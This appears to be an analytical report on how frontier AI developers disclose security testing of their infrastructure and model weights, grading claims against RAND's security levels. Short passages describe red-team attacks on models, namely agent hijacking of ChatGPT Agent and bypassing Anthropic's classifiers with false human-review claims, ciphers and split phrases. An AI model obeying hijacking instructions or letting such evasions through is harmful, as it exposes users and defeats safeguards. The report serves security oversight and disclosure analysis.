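# Security testing claims in frontier AI developers' published safety documents

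## Safety documents and the kinds of security test they mention

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The most relevant here are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI. They all publish documents about the dangers of their models and how they control those dangers, and in these documents they often state that outside experts test the company's security. "Security" here means the protection of the company's own infrastructure (its computers, networks, cloud accounts, offices and staff access). The statement is usually a short sentence, and most readers have no other information about what the testers did.

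The most valuable thing to steal from such a company is a model's weights, the values it learned in training. Whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, the only other things a thief needs are the model's architecture (the layout of its parts), which the weights may reveal, and the computing power to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) at the time.

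A developer that sells access to a model can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but none of these controls apply to someone who has stolen the weights. Anthropic gave this as the reason for its weight security when it tightened protections around Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, because training teaches a model to refuse certain requests, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could remove them and distribute the unrestricted model at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that whoever ends up with stolen weights would have no reputation, legal department or paying customers to worry about.

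The same report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. It cited press stories about models from Meta and Mistral. The lack of a confirmed theft is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

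A private company's security is a public question because other people bear much of the harm if the weights of a dangerous model get out. RAND accepted that a company cannot responsibly publish everything about its defences. But it worried that one security team's idiosyncratic view of the threat could have effects far beyond the company, and it wanted policymakers and other outsiders to share an understanding of how security measures translate into actual security. The RAND report's lead author, Nevo, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem, even though companies have a strong incentive to protect their intellectual property.

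### Where the claims appear

A safety framework is a company's own policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one. By December 2025 twelve had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and eleven of the twelve (all but the South Korean firm Naver) covered the security of model weights. Frameworks mostly describe how a company will protect a model if it reaches a certain capability. Their readers are governments, researchers, journalists and the company's own staff.

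Security promises vary in firmness, even within one document. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of that first framework, describes itself as voluntary. A table lists the company's own plans in one column and its recommendations for the whole industry in the next. The phrase "security roughly in line with RAND SL4" (a high grade on a scale discussed below) is in the second column, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally, so it would be wrong to quote the phrase as a pledge. The policy's changelog lists nine versions up to July 2026, five of them from 2026, so a claim about what "the framework" requires needs a version number.

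A developer publishes a system card with a particular model to report what tests it ran, what risks it found and what safeguards it put in place for that model. Researchers and customers read the card, and most of it concerns the model's behaviour, so a remark about the company's infrastructure can be easy to miss or misread. Such a remark may describe a standing practice rather than anything the company did for that release.

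Anthropic introduced a newer kind of document, the risk report, in February 2026. It is a company-wide account of catastrophic risk that covers the models' capabilities, how they might cause harm and the measures against that harm. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company committed to publishing a risk report every three to six months. These reports should be a better source than a framework on what testers actually did, since their purpose is to report. But Anthropic publishes them with redactions, and its policy lists its training methods and the "organizations with whom we work" as examples of sensitive material. Anthropic could therefore redact the name of a testing firm.

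Developers write legal compliance frameworks to meet a law or an official code. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). Its topics include security risk management and input from external experts. OpenAI's older safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, remains in force and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law now requires. Anthropic also handles its statutory duties in separate documents. A company can therefore have two frameworks for different readers, and a security promise in one may not appear in the other. The compliance document arguably deserves more weight, because California's law requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish.

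The last kind of document is the security or trust page, written for business customers whose purchasing departments want to know that a supplier protects their data. The company's security team can change it at any time, often without leaving a date or an earlier version for comparison. The page mostly describes the company's practices, such as encrypting data, holding certain certificates and hiring firms to test its products. Customers who want the evidence usually have to ask for it, and often have to sign a confidentiality agreement first.

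### What the testers do

Developers' safety documents mention half a dozen ways to check whether a model's weights are secure, for example when the weights are in one file on a rented cloud server and forty researchers have some reason to use it. These checks differ considerably in what they can find.

In a *vulnerability scan*, a program compares the company's machines with a catalogue of known flaws. It might report that the server with the weights file runs an outdated encryption library, but it doesn't test whether an intruder could use that flaw to reach the file.

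In a *penetration test*, people have permission to attack a specified list of systems before a deadline. They might discover that an old password still opens the cloud account and that the account gives access to the server. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8* reproduces a control text from NIST, the American standards agency, which describes penetration testing as going beyond automated scanning but working within constraints that include time, resources and skills. If the researchers' laptops are not on the list, the results don't show whether those laptops are secure.

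In a *security red-team exercise* the attackers get a goal. The glossary entry for NIST's *red team exercise* speaks of a "simulated adversarial attempt to compromise organizational missions or business processes". Here the goal would be a copy of the weights file, by whatever route works, and the team might telephone the help desk, pose as one of the forty researchers and talk someone into resetting a password. ATO Pathways, a site that carries NIST's text on these exercises, lists email, telephone calls and glancing over shoulders among the permitted methods. The exercise tests the defenders too, since a team that copies half the file before anyone notices has found a second problem. (People also use "red-teaming" for attempts to make a model misbehave, which leave the company's infrastructure alone.)

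In an *audit*, the auditor compares what the company does with a set of written criteria, without attacking its systems. For example, if a rule requires two people to approve any access to the weights file, the auditor asks for last quarter's access records and checks that two people approved each access.

*Certification* can follow a successful audit against a recognised standard. An auditor states that the company's security programme meets the standard (ISO 27001) or that the controls the company described operated over a period of months (SOC 2 Type II). Whether a certificate covers the server that holds the weights file depends on its scope.

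In a *bug bounty*, a company offers money to any outsider who reports a flaw within rules that it sets. Someone who found a way from the public website to the server holding the model's weights would be paid only if the rules covered that server, which they may not. The bounty that Anthropic mentioned alongside its 2025 protections focused on its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and bypassing all of them would not bring anyone closer to obtaining the weights.

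### RAND's five security levels

The term "RAND SL4" in Anthropic's policy comes from the 2024 RAND report. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier AI companies and national security officials, and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and assessed which of these methods each class could carry out. Security levels 1 to 5 describe the protection a system needs against each class, from weakest to strongest, and each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND listed concrete measures for every level, including testing.

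| Level | Attackers it should stop | Testing that RAND recommends |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | The company's own security team looks for flaws at least once a year |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | An accredited outside organisation reviews and penetration-tests the system before the company considers it secure; a bug bounty |
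| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Continuous penetration testing, plus tests of physical security; an elite, well-funded outside red team with access to designs, code and employee credentials |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Ongoing red-teaming of the interfaces to the weights and of the site that holds them; outside testers with a record against foreign intelligence services; automated and manual attempts to get weights out |
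| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A dedicated team of top specialists searching for vulnerabilities that nobody has yet reported |

The difference between SL2 and SL3 matters most to a reader of company documents, because a company at either level could truthfully write that third-party experts test its security. At SL2, it is enough for an accredited firm to test the system before the company considers it secure. At SL3, the outside team starts with employee credentials so that it can act as an insider, and it can ask for any further access that would let it test another part of the system. RAND also wants two independent layers of defence at this level, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely. The testers try each layer separately, and if either fails, the whole system counts as having failed.

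At SL4, some tests assume that the attacker is already inside. The company places software within the protected setup that holds the weights, and the software repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an internet address. If it ever succeeds, the isolation is flawed. People also search manually for inventive ways out, starting from the server. The number of independent layers rises to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

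RAND wrote that its lists of measures for each security level were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, so a company that says it meets SL3 is giving its own interpretation of a research report unless someone else has checked. The experts agreed closely about SL1 and SL2, disagreed over details at SL3, and were divided on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was out of reach and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

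The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) turns the scheme's top level into detailed requirements, such as isolated "weight enclaves" that each sit within a single facility and have a cap on how much data can leave. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to research know-how, which is harder to guard because a brief conversation can reveal some of it.

The press also uses the scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *Financial Times* story of 4 December 2026 on security reviews of the two companies. In that story, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3, which by RAND's definitions is roughly enough to keep out criminal gangs but not enough to rely on against a government.

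## What a security testing claim must say to be informative

A company at RAND's SL2 and one at SL3 could both truthfully write "external experts regularly test our security". The sentence leaves out how often the experts test, which systems they attack and nearly everything else that separates the two companies.

Official standards leave the same things open. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue written for American federal agencies, covers penetration testing in one sentence with two blanks, where each organisation fills in how often it tests and which systems. An organisation that tests one minor server every five years would comply with that wording. The catalogue lists independent testers, red-team exercises and attempts to get past a building's physical controls as separate, optional additions, so a reader told only that a company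 follows the basic control can't assume it does any of them.

### Seven questions and three grades

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six well-known red-teaming exercises and found no standard for what organisers should disclose. Only three led to published examples of the harmful behaviour that testers had found. The paper proposed a list of questions for anyone running such an exercise. The questions cover which version of the model the team will attack, what threat it has in mind, who is on the team and what resources they have, who will see the findings, and how the organisation will reduce the risks.

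The seven questions below serve a similar purpose for claims about a company's own security. Each answer is graded *absent* if the company doesn't give one, *generic* if the words would fit almost any competitor, and *specific* if it rules something out, so that a person who knew the facts could show it to be false. The examples in the table are invented.

| Question | Generic answer | Specific answer |
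|---|---|---|
| What did the testers test? | "Our systems" | The cloud accounts and servers that hold model weights, but not staff laptops |
| Who were they? | "Third-party experts" | A named firm |
| When, and how often? | "Regularly" | Three weeks in March 2026, the second such test in a year |
| What attacker did they imitate? | "Sophisticated threats" | An employee with ordinary research access who wants to copy the weights |
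| What did they find? | "Valuable insights" | Two critical flaws and nine lesser ones; they reached the server but couldn't copy the file |
| What did the company fix? | "We address findings promptly" | Both critical flaws within a week, which the testers rechecked; three lesser flaws remain |
| Who can confirm it? | "Independently verified" | The firm, which published its own summary |

Naming the tester lets readers look up the firm's record and ask it questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, found that developers sometimes don't name the outside evaluators they use. But a name doesn't establish that the tester is independent. NIST counts testers as independent if they have no real or apparent conflict of interest over the development, operation or management of the systems they attack. An outside consultancy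 that designed the company's network would not qualify.

The timing of security testing matters because companies keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. To be specific, a claim should give the date of a single test or the interval at which a standing practice is repeated, such as every six months.

The question about the attacker covers both skill and starting point. A tester who starts with an employee's password, as at SL3, will find different flaws from one who starts outside with no access. Developers seldom give these details. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that AI companies and their evaluators typically do not publish a substantive threat model, meaning an account of who might attack and how. Their survey mostly covered tests of models, but there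 is no obvious reason to expect more detail about tests of networks.

A report of "no critical findings" is ambiguous. It could mean that the defences were excellent, or that the testers had only four days and a short list of systems. A reader can't tell which without knowing the test's scope, its length and the attacker it simulated, so how to interpret one detail of a test often depends on the others. A report of serious flaws can be reassuring if it comes with evidence that the company fixed them and that the testers tried again.

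Someone outside the company can confirm a claim only if they have seen the evidence and are free to talk about it. A testing firm under a confidentiality agreement knows what happened but may not be allowed to disclose it.

Adding the grades up into a score would be a mistake, because a company could give seven specific answers about its customer-support chatbot and still tell the reader nothing about how it protects its model weights.

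### Tested, tests, will test, may test

A company can write that it tested its security, tests it, will test it or may test it, and the verb form it chooses limits what else a reader can learn from the claim.

"We tested" describes an event, so the claim is false if the event didn't happen. All seven questions about the event have answers, even if the company doesn't give them.

A claim such as "we test regularly" describes a habit. It can stay on a web page for years, and readers can't tell whether the latest test took place last month or three years ago, because "regularly" sets no interval. The company would have to describe at least one actual test to say what the testers found and what it fixed.

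An announcement of future testing is a promise, so it can name the tester and the scope but cannot include findings. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI announced a coming "internal security sprint", in which researchers from a firm called Cathedral would use OpenAI's own models to attack the company's defences. Four days later it announced that another firm, Hacktron, would examine the connections between OpenAI's systems and outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Both announcements name the tester, but only the second gives a scope. The value of such a promise depends on what follows, and a reader who notes the date can check later whether the company reported a result.

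If a company says it "may engage third parties to assess its controls", it has committed to nothing, because the statement is true even if the company never engages any.

Summaries easily lose these differences, so a claim should be graded on the verb in the original document. Someone who reads that a company "will" hire testers might write that it "uses" them, and the next person might write that the testers tested its systems.

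### What did the testers test?

The first of the seven questions causes the most difficulty, largely because of the term "red-teaming". Feffer and colleagues trace it to the American military, which by the 1960s used "red team" for people who played the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the term for simulated attacks on an organisation, and AI developers later applied it to their models. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws "in an AI system", such as discriminatory outputs. All six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined targeted models or chatbots.

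AI red-teaming and red-teaming in computer security have overlapped little. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on a review of 99 papers about the former and 69 about the latter. Every AI paper described an attack on an AI component, and no computer security paper did. None of the AI papers described scanning a network for weaknesses or breaking in through ordinary software. Even people who test AI systems for a living use the term "red-teaming" in different ways. In the interview study *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that developers hire as testers described simulated attacks that look for technical risks, while a risk management expert described "testing in advance to avoid AI output harmful content".

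When a system card mentions "external red-teaming" without naming a target, the target is most likely the model. The same caution applies to "external testing". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models, and none of the three kinds it describes tests the company's own network.

If a company doesn't name the target of a test, readers may be able to infer it from the testers' access, goal, and professions. A tester of infrastructure might get a staff account or a list of servers, whereas a tester of a model gets permission to send it requests. The goal might be to get a dangerous answer from a model or to copy a file from a server. Virologists, for example, are more likely to be hired to test a model than a cloud account.

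Products are harder to classify because they combine a model with ordinary software. In July 2025 a team from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI systems, attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new vulnerabilities. The team first thought that other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, which feeds the agent instructions that divert it from its task, and succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

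This was security testing in the ordinary sense, and OpenAI's account of it is unusually informative. But the likely victim of an attack was a customer, and OpenAI doesn't describe any route from the user's session to its internal network or model weights. The test therefore supports a claim about the product and very little else.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are classifier filters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) uses the word "security" throughout and thanks the testers for improving "the security of our systems". The testers got text past the filters by falsely stating that a human had reviewed it. They also hid requests in ciphers and split harmful phrases into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic patched the first weakness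 and restructured the safeguard in response to another attack. These details are specific, but they concern a model safeguard rather than the protection of the weights.

"Fixed" also means different things for different targets. A small code change often removes a software flaw, as it did in ChatGPT Agent. Many weaknesses in models have no known fix, as Sinha and colleagues point out, and developers can only make attacks harder. For example, OpenAI reports that from May 2025 UK AISI tried to get round the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. Towards the end, the institute could still find attacks that evaded all the safeguards, but these took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI also mentions flaws that let malicious content be "inputted or exfiltrated without triggering moderation". Here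 "exfiltrated" means that harmful text got out of the product past a filter, whereas in a discussion of infrastructure it would suggest stolen data.

"Penetration test" is usually a safer term than "red-teaming", but it can also mislead. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies, published a table comparing their use of outside evaluators with the EU's code of practice. The GPT-5 entry credits UK AISI with work on cyber, biological and chemical capabilities, "plus safeguard penetration testing". The phrase is best read as another name for model red-teaming, though a reader who searched the table for "penetration testing" might conclude that a government agency had attacked OpenAI's network. That part of the table covers independent evaluation of models, and the deepest access it lists for any evaluator is the ability to send requests to versions of the model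 without filters or without training to refuse. This access is suited to attacking a safeguard, which is what OpenAI says UK AISI did.

A 2026 exercise came closer to testing infrastructure. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company and found several new vulnerabilities.

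The next table grades the two government collaborations and, for comparison, a typical generic claim.

| Question | "We run regular external penetration tests" | OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent | Anthropic on its classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the testers test? | Absent | Specific (a product) | Specific (a model safeguard) |
| Who were they? | Generic | Specific | Specific |
| When, and how often? | Generic | Specific | Generic ("over the past year") |
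| What attacker did they imitate? | Absent | Generic ("a sophisticated attacker") | Generic |
| What did they find? | Absent | Specific | Specific |
| What did the company fix? | Absent | Specific | Specific for some findings |
| Who can confirm it? | Absent | Specific (CAISI) | Specific (CAISI and UK AISI) |

The grades in the last row are justified because one of the testers' own institutions publicly confirmed that the work took place. Less than two weeks after the companies published their accounts, NIST (2025) stated that CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to identify security issues. It referred readers to the companies' posts for the improvements that followed, so the details still come from the companies.

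Some specialists would object to sorting tests by target. Sinha and colleagues argue that the division between AI and software is artificial to attackers, who take whichever route is easiest, and they want a single team to test both. This is a good argument about how companies should test, and it makes the first question more important for readers of the results. The same researchers note that a system can be vulnerable even if each of its parts is secure, because the parts interact in unexpected ways. Brundage and colleagues make a similar point about whole companies. An assessor who examines one component and draws a conclusion about the organisation has made what they call an abstraction error. Successful tests of a company's individual products would therefore not amount to a test of the company as a whole.

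### How much a claim should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why generic claims carry so little information. For a reader who wants to know whether a company's security is strong, it runs:

P(strong | claim) = P(claim | strong) × P(strong) ÷ [P(claim | strong) × P(strong) + P(claim | weak) × P(weak)]

P(strong) is the probability the reader assigned to the company having strong security before seeing the claim. P(claim | strong) is the probability that a company with strong security could truthfully make the claim, and P(claim | weak) is the same probability for a company with weak security. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI developers, so the numbers below are illustrative.

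A true claim about security testing is barely informative if most companies with weak security could also make it. Suppose there are 200 companies, 100 with strong security and 100 with weak security, and that 95 of the strong companies and 85 of the weak ones could truthfully write that they have "regular external penetration tests". A reader who picks a company at random should start with a 50% estimate that its security is strong. Of the 180 companies that could make the claim, 95 are strong, so seeing it should raise the reader's estimate to only about 53%.

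Suppose next that 40 of the strong companies and 5 of the weak ones could truthfully report a dated test by a named firm, with a stated scope and the critical findings fixed. Since 40 of those 45 companies are strong, the estimate rises to about 89%.

A claim is informative if strong companies make it much more often than weak ones. The generic claim is only about 1.1 times as common among strong companies as among weak ones, while the detailed claim is 8 times as common. The detailed claim is informative even though most strong companies couldn't make it, because weak companies can so rarely make it. Even a sceptic who starts out 20% confident that a company is strong would reach about 67% after the detailed claim, but only about 22% after the generic one.

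By the same arithmetic, a detailed claim about the wrong target is of little use. A company could work well with CAISI on flaws in a product while protecting its model weights badly. If 60 of the strong companies and 50 of the weak ones could report a test like ChatGPT Agent's, the estimated probability that a company reporting one protects its weights well would rise only to about 55%.

### Selective claims and silent companies

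One objection to this measure is that companies choose what to publish, so a specific claim may be accurate in every detail and still describe the one test that went well. Brundage and colleagues note that public information about AI evaluations rarely lets a reader tell whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. Outside testers can't always supply the missing information. OpenAI's published contract excerpts for pre-release assessments of its models require testers to submit their publications for approval and make the terms of the agreement confidential. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI also has the final say over what its system cards contain about outside evaluations. These arrangements concern tests of models, and a contract for a test of infrastructure could be looser or stricter.

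A claim can be much weaker evidence when the company chooses which results to publish. Suppose that, as in the example, a single test has a 40% chance of producing a favourable report for a strong company and a 5% chance for a weak one, but that a company runs several tests and publishes only the best result. With five independent tests, about 92% of strong companies and 23% of weak ones would have a favourable report to publish, and the reader's estimate of the chance that the company is strong would rise to about 80% instead of 89%. With twenty tests, nearly all strong companies and 64% of weak ones would have one, and the estimate would reach only about 61%. In practice, tests of the same company would tend to find the same weaknesses, so a weak company would be less likely to get a lucky result than if the tests were independent.

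The objection is a good reason to be strict about two of the seven questions. If a company states how many tests it ran in the year, the reader knows how many results are missing. Testers who are free to confirm the claim can also mention what the company left out. Announcing a test in advance helps too. OpenAI has publicly named Cathedral and Hacktron, so it will find it harder to drop an embarrassing result unnoticed. A company can also be selective about which systems it tests, for example by choosing only its best-defended servers, but a specific scope at least lets the reader see which systems are missing. Generic claims are just as open to selection and contain nothing the reader can check.

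The other objection is that a company may test thoroughly without disclosing it. Feffer and colleagues could study only what companies had disclosed, and they accepted that developers might be doing effective work privately. Developers also give reasons for withholding security findings, such as the risk of helping an attacker, and some of those reasons are sound.

Bayes' rule applies to silence as well as to claims. In the example, 60 of the strong companies and 95 of the weak ones could not make the detailed claim. If every company that could make it did so, silence would lower the reader's estimate from 50% to about 39%. If only half of them published, the silent group would include 80 strong companies for every 97.5 weak ones, and the estimate would fall only to about 45%. The estimate for a company that did publish would still be 89%, provided that strong and weak companies were equally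 willing to publish. Silence is therefore a poor reason to call a company insecure, but a company can't expect outsiders to give it credit for tests it hasn't disclosed.

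## Anthropic's claims, from its ASL-3 standard to its risk reports

Anthropic first wrote about testing its own security in September 2023 and has changed the wording several times since. The most demanding version dates from May 2025. The company dropped that version from its policy nine months later, but continued to strengthen its defences and describe them in other documents.

### A red team in 2023, an audit criterion in 2025

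In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. It placed its own models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Before training such a model, Anthropic would secure its weights well enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense.

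The last page of the policy deals with testing in two sentences. One lists penetration testing among the things that "all should contribute", along with diverse security experience, experience of real incidents and funding. The other requires Anthropic to have a "dedicated, resourced security red team" that can see its designs and code at any time and helps to test its defences against insiders. This team resembles the one that RAND's report recommends at SL3, and Anthropic had consulted the report's authors before it was published. RAND recommends a team from outside the company, but Anthropic didn't specify who would employ its team, so a group of its own staff would have satisfied the wording.

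Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints that version's ASL-3 Security Standard in full. Under the standard, Anthropic had to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights" by meeting four criteria. These cover threat modelling (working out who might attack and how), security controls, audits, and the systems of business partners that run its models.

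The ASL-3 standard covers testing under audits, and required Anthropic to develop plans to assess its security programme and share the findings with management. Anthropic expected this to include independent checks of its threat model, an audit of a sample of its controls, and "periodic, broadly scoped, and independent testing with expert red-teamers". The red-teamers had to be renowned in the industry and recognised in competitive challenges, presumably hacking contests or similar events.

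The standard describes the tester unusually well. Someone who knew the firm's name could look up its record in competitions, and a test of one minor server would not count as broadly scoped. But the commitment is weaker than the description. Anthropic promised to develop plans that it *expected* to include testing. The standard does not define how often "periodic" testing must happen, and it requires Anthropic to share the findings only with its own management. It also no longer includes the standing red team, with access to design and code, that Anthropic had described in 2023.

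### What Anthropic reported in May 2025

Anthropic activated the standard the same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. It couldn't rule out that the model needed this level of protection, though it hadn't established this. Anthropic reported that it had added more than 100 security controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just inside the 5–10% range expected under the standard.

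In the report, Anthropic wrote that it "used red team exercises to simulate attacks" as part of its threat modelling. This describes completed exercises, but doesn't specify whether the red team came from outside the company. Anthropic also wrote that third-party audits of its initial design "revealed important suggestions" for improving its controls. This wording is candid in that it implies the design had flaws. But the suggestions could have concerned anything from a missing control around the weights to clearer paperwork, and Anthropic didn't say which it adopted. It mentioned only a "defined process" for investigating and fixing audit findings.

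Anthropic said it would "continue regularly engaging with world-class penetration testers and security red teamers". These experts probe "our infrastructure and product" for weaknesses that could compromise the protection of the weights, and they simulate attacks to check that safeguards work. In broad terms, then, they test the company's systems and not just whether a model can be made to misbehave. Anthropic named no tester of its infrastructure in the report, and gave no date, list of systems or finding from such a test. It also dropped the standard's reference to competition results, which a reader could have looked up, and a reader has no similar way to check the description "world-class".

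The half of the report about misuse discloses much more. There Anthropic named the bug-bounty company HackerOne as its partner in a bounty that tested the filters around Claude Sonnet 3.7. It disclosed that the bounty and other red-teaming had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards), said it had identified remedies, and referred readers to a separate report for more. It also named Deloitte and SecureBio among the organisations whose experts it consulted about biological threats. On its *Voluntary commitments* page, Anthropic names UK AISI, CAISI and METR as outside testers of its models. The company evidently has no general rule against naming testers, though it may have reasons to treat those who attack its network differently.

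Two items on Anthropic's list of planned improvements affect how much a reader can infer from any test. The company planned to resolve and reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some people or systems were exempt from some of them in May 2025. A test that avoided the exemptions would have made the defences look better than they were. Anthropic also planned to use external experts more often, including for penetration testing, but didn't say how often it had used them before.

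### The attackers that the standard excludes

The ASL-3 Security Standard covers hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees. It also covers state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic placed three kinds of attacker out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for example through new methods of attack or by compromising an insider;
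- about ten non-state groups with the resources or backing of a state, which can develop new attacks using flaws that nobody has yet reported;
- "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

The last exclusion, sophisticated insiders, is broader than the name suggests, because it covers anyone with permission to use the weights, whatever their skill. An employee without that permission counts as a "basic" insider, even if they are a skilled hacker. Anthropic did have some protection against the excluded insiders. Anyone who wanted access to the weights had to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired after a limited time.

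RAND's SL3 red team starts with employee credentials and can ask for further access. Testers who did only what Anthropic's standard requires could start from a sales account and never try to misuse a researcher's access to the weights. Anthropic's testers may have tried this anyway, but the company hasn't said what access it gave them.

Anthropic's reason for the exclusions has also changed. In version 2.2 (2025), it left out the states that target it and the ten or so state-backed groups because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that February, excludes state attackers and sophisticated insiders on the grounds that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Unlike the 2025 reason, this one is compatible with these attackers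 having a great deal to gain from the weights. By then, the standard no longer included Anthropic's 2023 aim of making theft expensive even for states.

### The dispute over cloud providers

Anthropic offers its models directly and through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All three companies develop their own AI models, and their staff run the data centres. In a public online exchange, a critic argued that this arrangement probably put Anthropic in breach of its own standard.

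The critic pointed to executives and data-centre managers at the cloud companies, who have the opportunity and a motive to access the weights. There might be tens or hundreds of them, depending on whom Anthropic regards as having authorised access. The critic thought it unlikely that Anthropic was highly protected against these people if the standard covers them. If they instead count as sophisticated insiders, Anthropic has excluded people who work for other companies with interests opposed to its own, which a reader of the policy would be unlikely to realise.

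The reply from Anthropic's side gave the writer's current impression that the company was highly protected against every group in scope, including partners' employees who have physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. The writer thought Anthropic was broadly keeping to the letter and spirit of the standard, but cautioned that they didn't make this decision and didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. They added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

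Part of the disagreement comes from the definition of sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defined them by their access to *systems that process* model weights. Read literally, a technician who maintains the servers but has no permission to touch the weights could count as a sophisticated insider. In the reply, the criterion was authorised access to the *weights themselves*, which puts the technician back in scope. The critic also distinguished permission to use the weights from permission to copy them to a new machine, and conceded that it makes sense to treat unauthorised copying as a breach even by someone with permission to use them.

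The critic showed that the standard is ambiguous, but had no evidence that anyone at a cloud company could steal the weights. The reply is weak evidence that they could not, since its author disclaimed detailed knowledge. A test could settle much of this dispute. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including penetration testing and protections against insiders, so someone has presumably attacked these systems with permission. If Anthropic published even a short account of what access the testers started with and how far they got, both sides would have firmer evidence.

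### Version 3.0 drops the criterion

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic dropped the ASL-3 Security Standard as a set of criteria, along with the expectation of independent testing by renowned red-teamers. The body of the new policy has no equivalent.

Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. On the security of model weights, the plan mentions only "a number of noteworthy security controls". The same sentence mentions "red-teaming" and "bug bounties", but these are to assess the threat of jailbreaks, according to the plan. Elsewhere in Anthropic's plans, red-teaming means attacking the company's safeguards against misuse or its methods for auditing models. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the phrase about noteworthy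 controls.

A generous reader could argue that the testing commitment survives, because the words "ASL-3 protections" link to Anthropic's May 2025 announcement and the company promises measures that are equally or more robust over time, with updates in its risk reports. Ending the outside penetration tests would then be a step backwards that the company ought to disclose. But Anthropic would decide for itself whether the remaining measures were as robust, and nobody could show that a year without an outside test had broken the policy. Under version 2.2, a critic could at least have asked to see the plans.

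Anthropic said it had found it "overly rigid" to list specific controls for future levels of AI capability. It preferred to set out what sort of argument a developer should make about the risk and which attackers the argument should address. Rigidity is a reasonable objection to requiring, say, that every laptop run only approved software, because a better defence may come along. It is a less convincing reason to drop independent testing, which works with any set of controls. If anything, a policy that relies on arguments needs testing more, because an argument that thieves can't reach the weights is much stronger if capable people have tried to reach them and failed.

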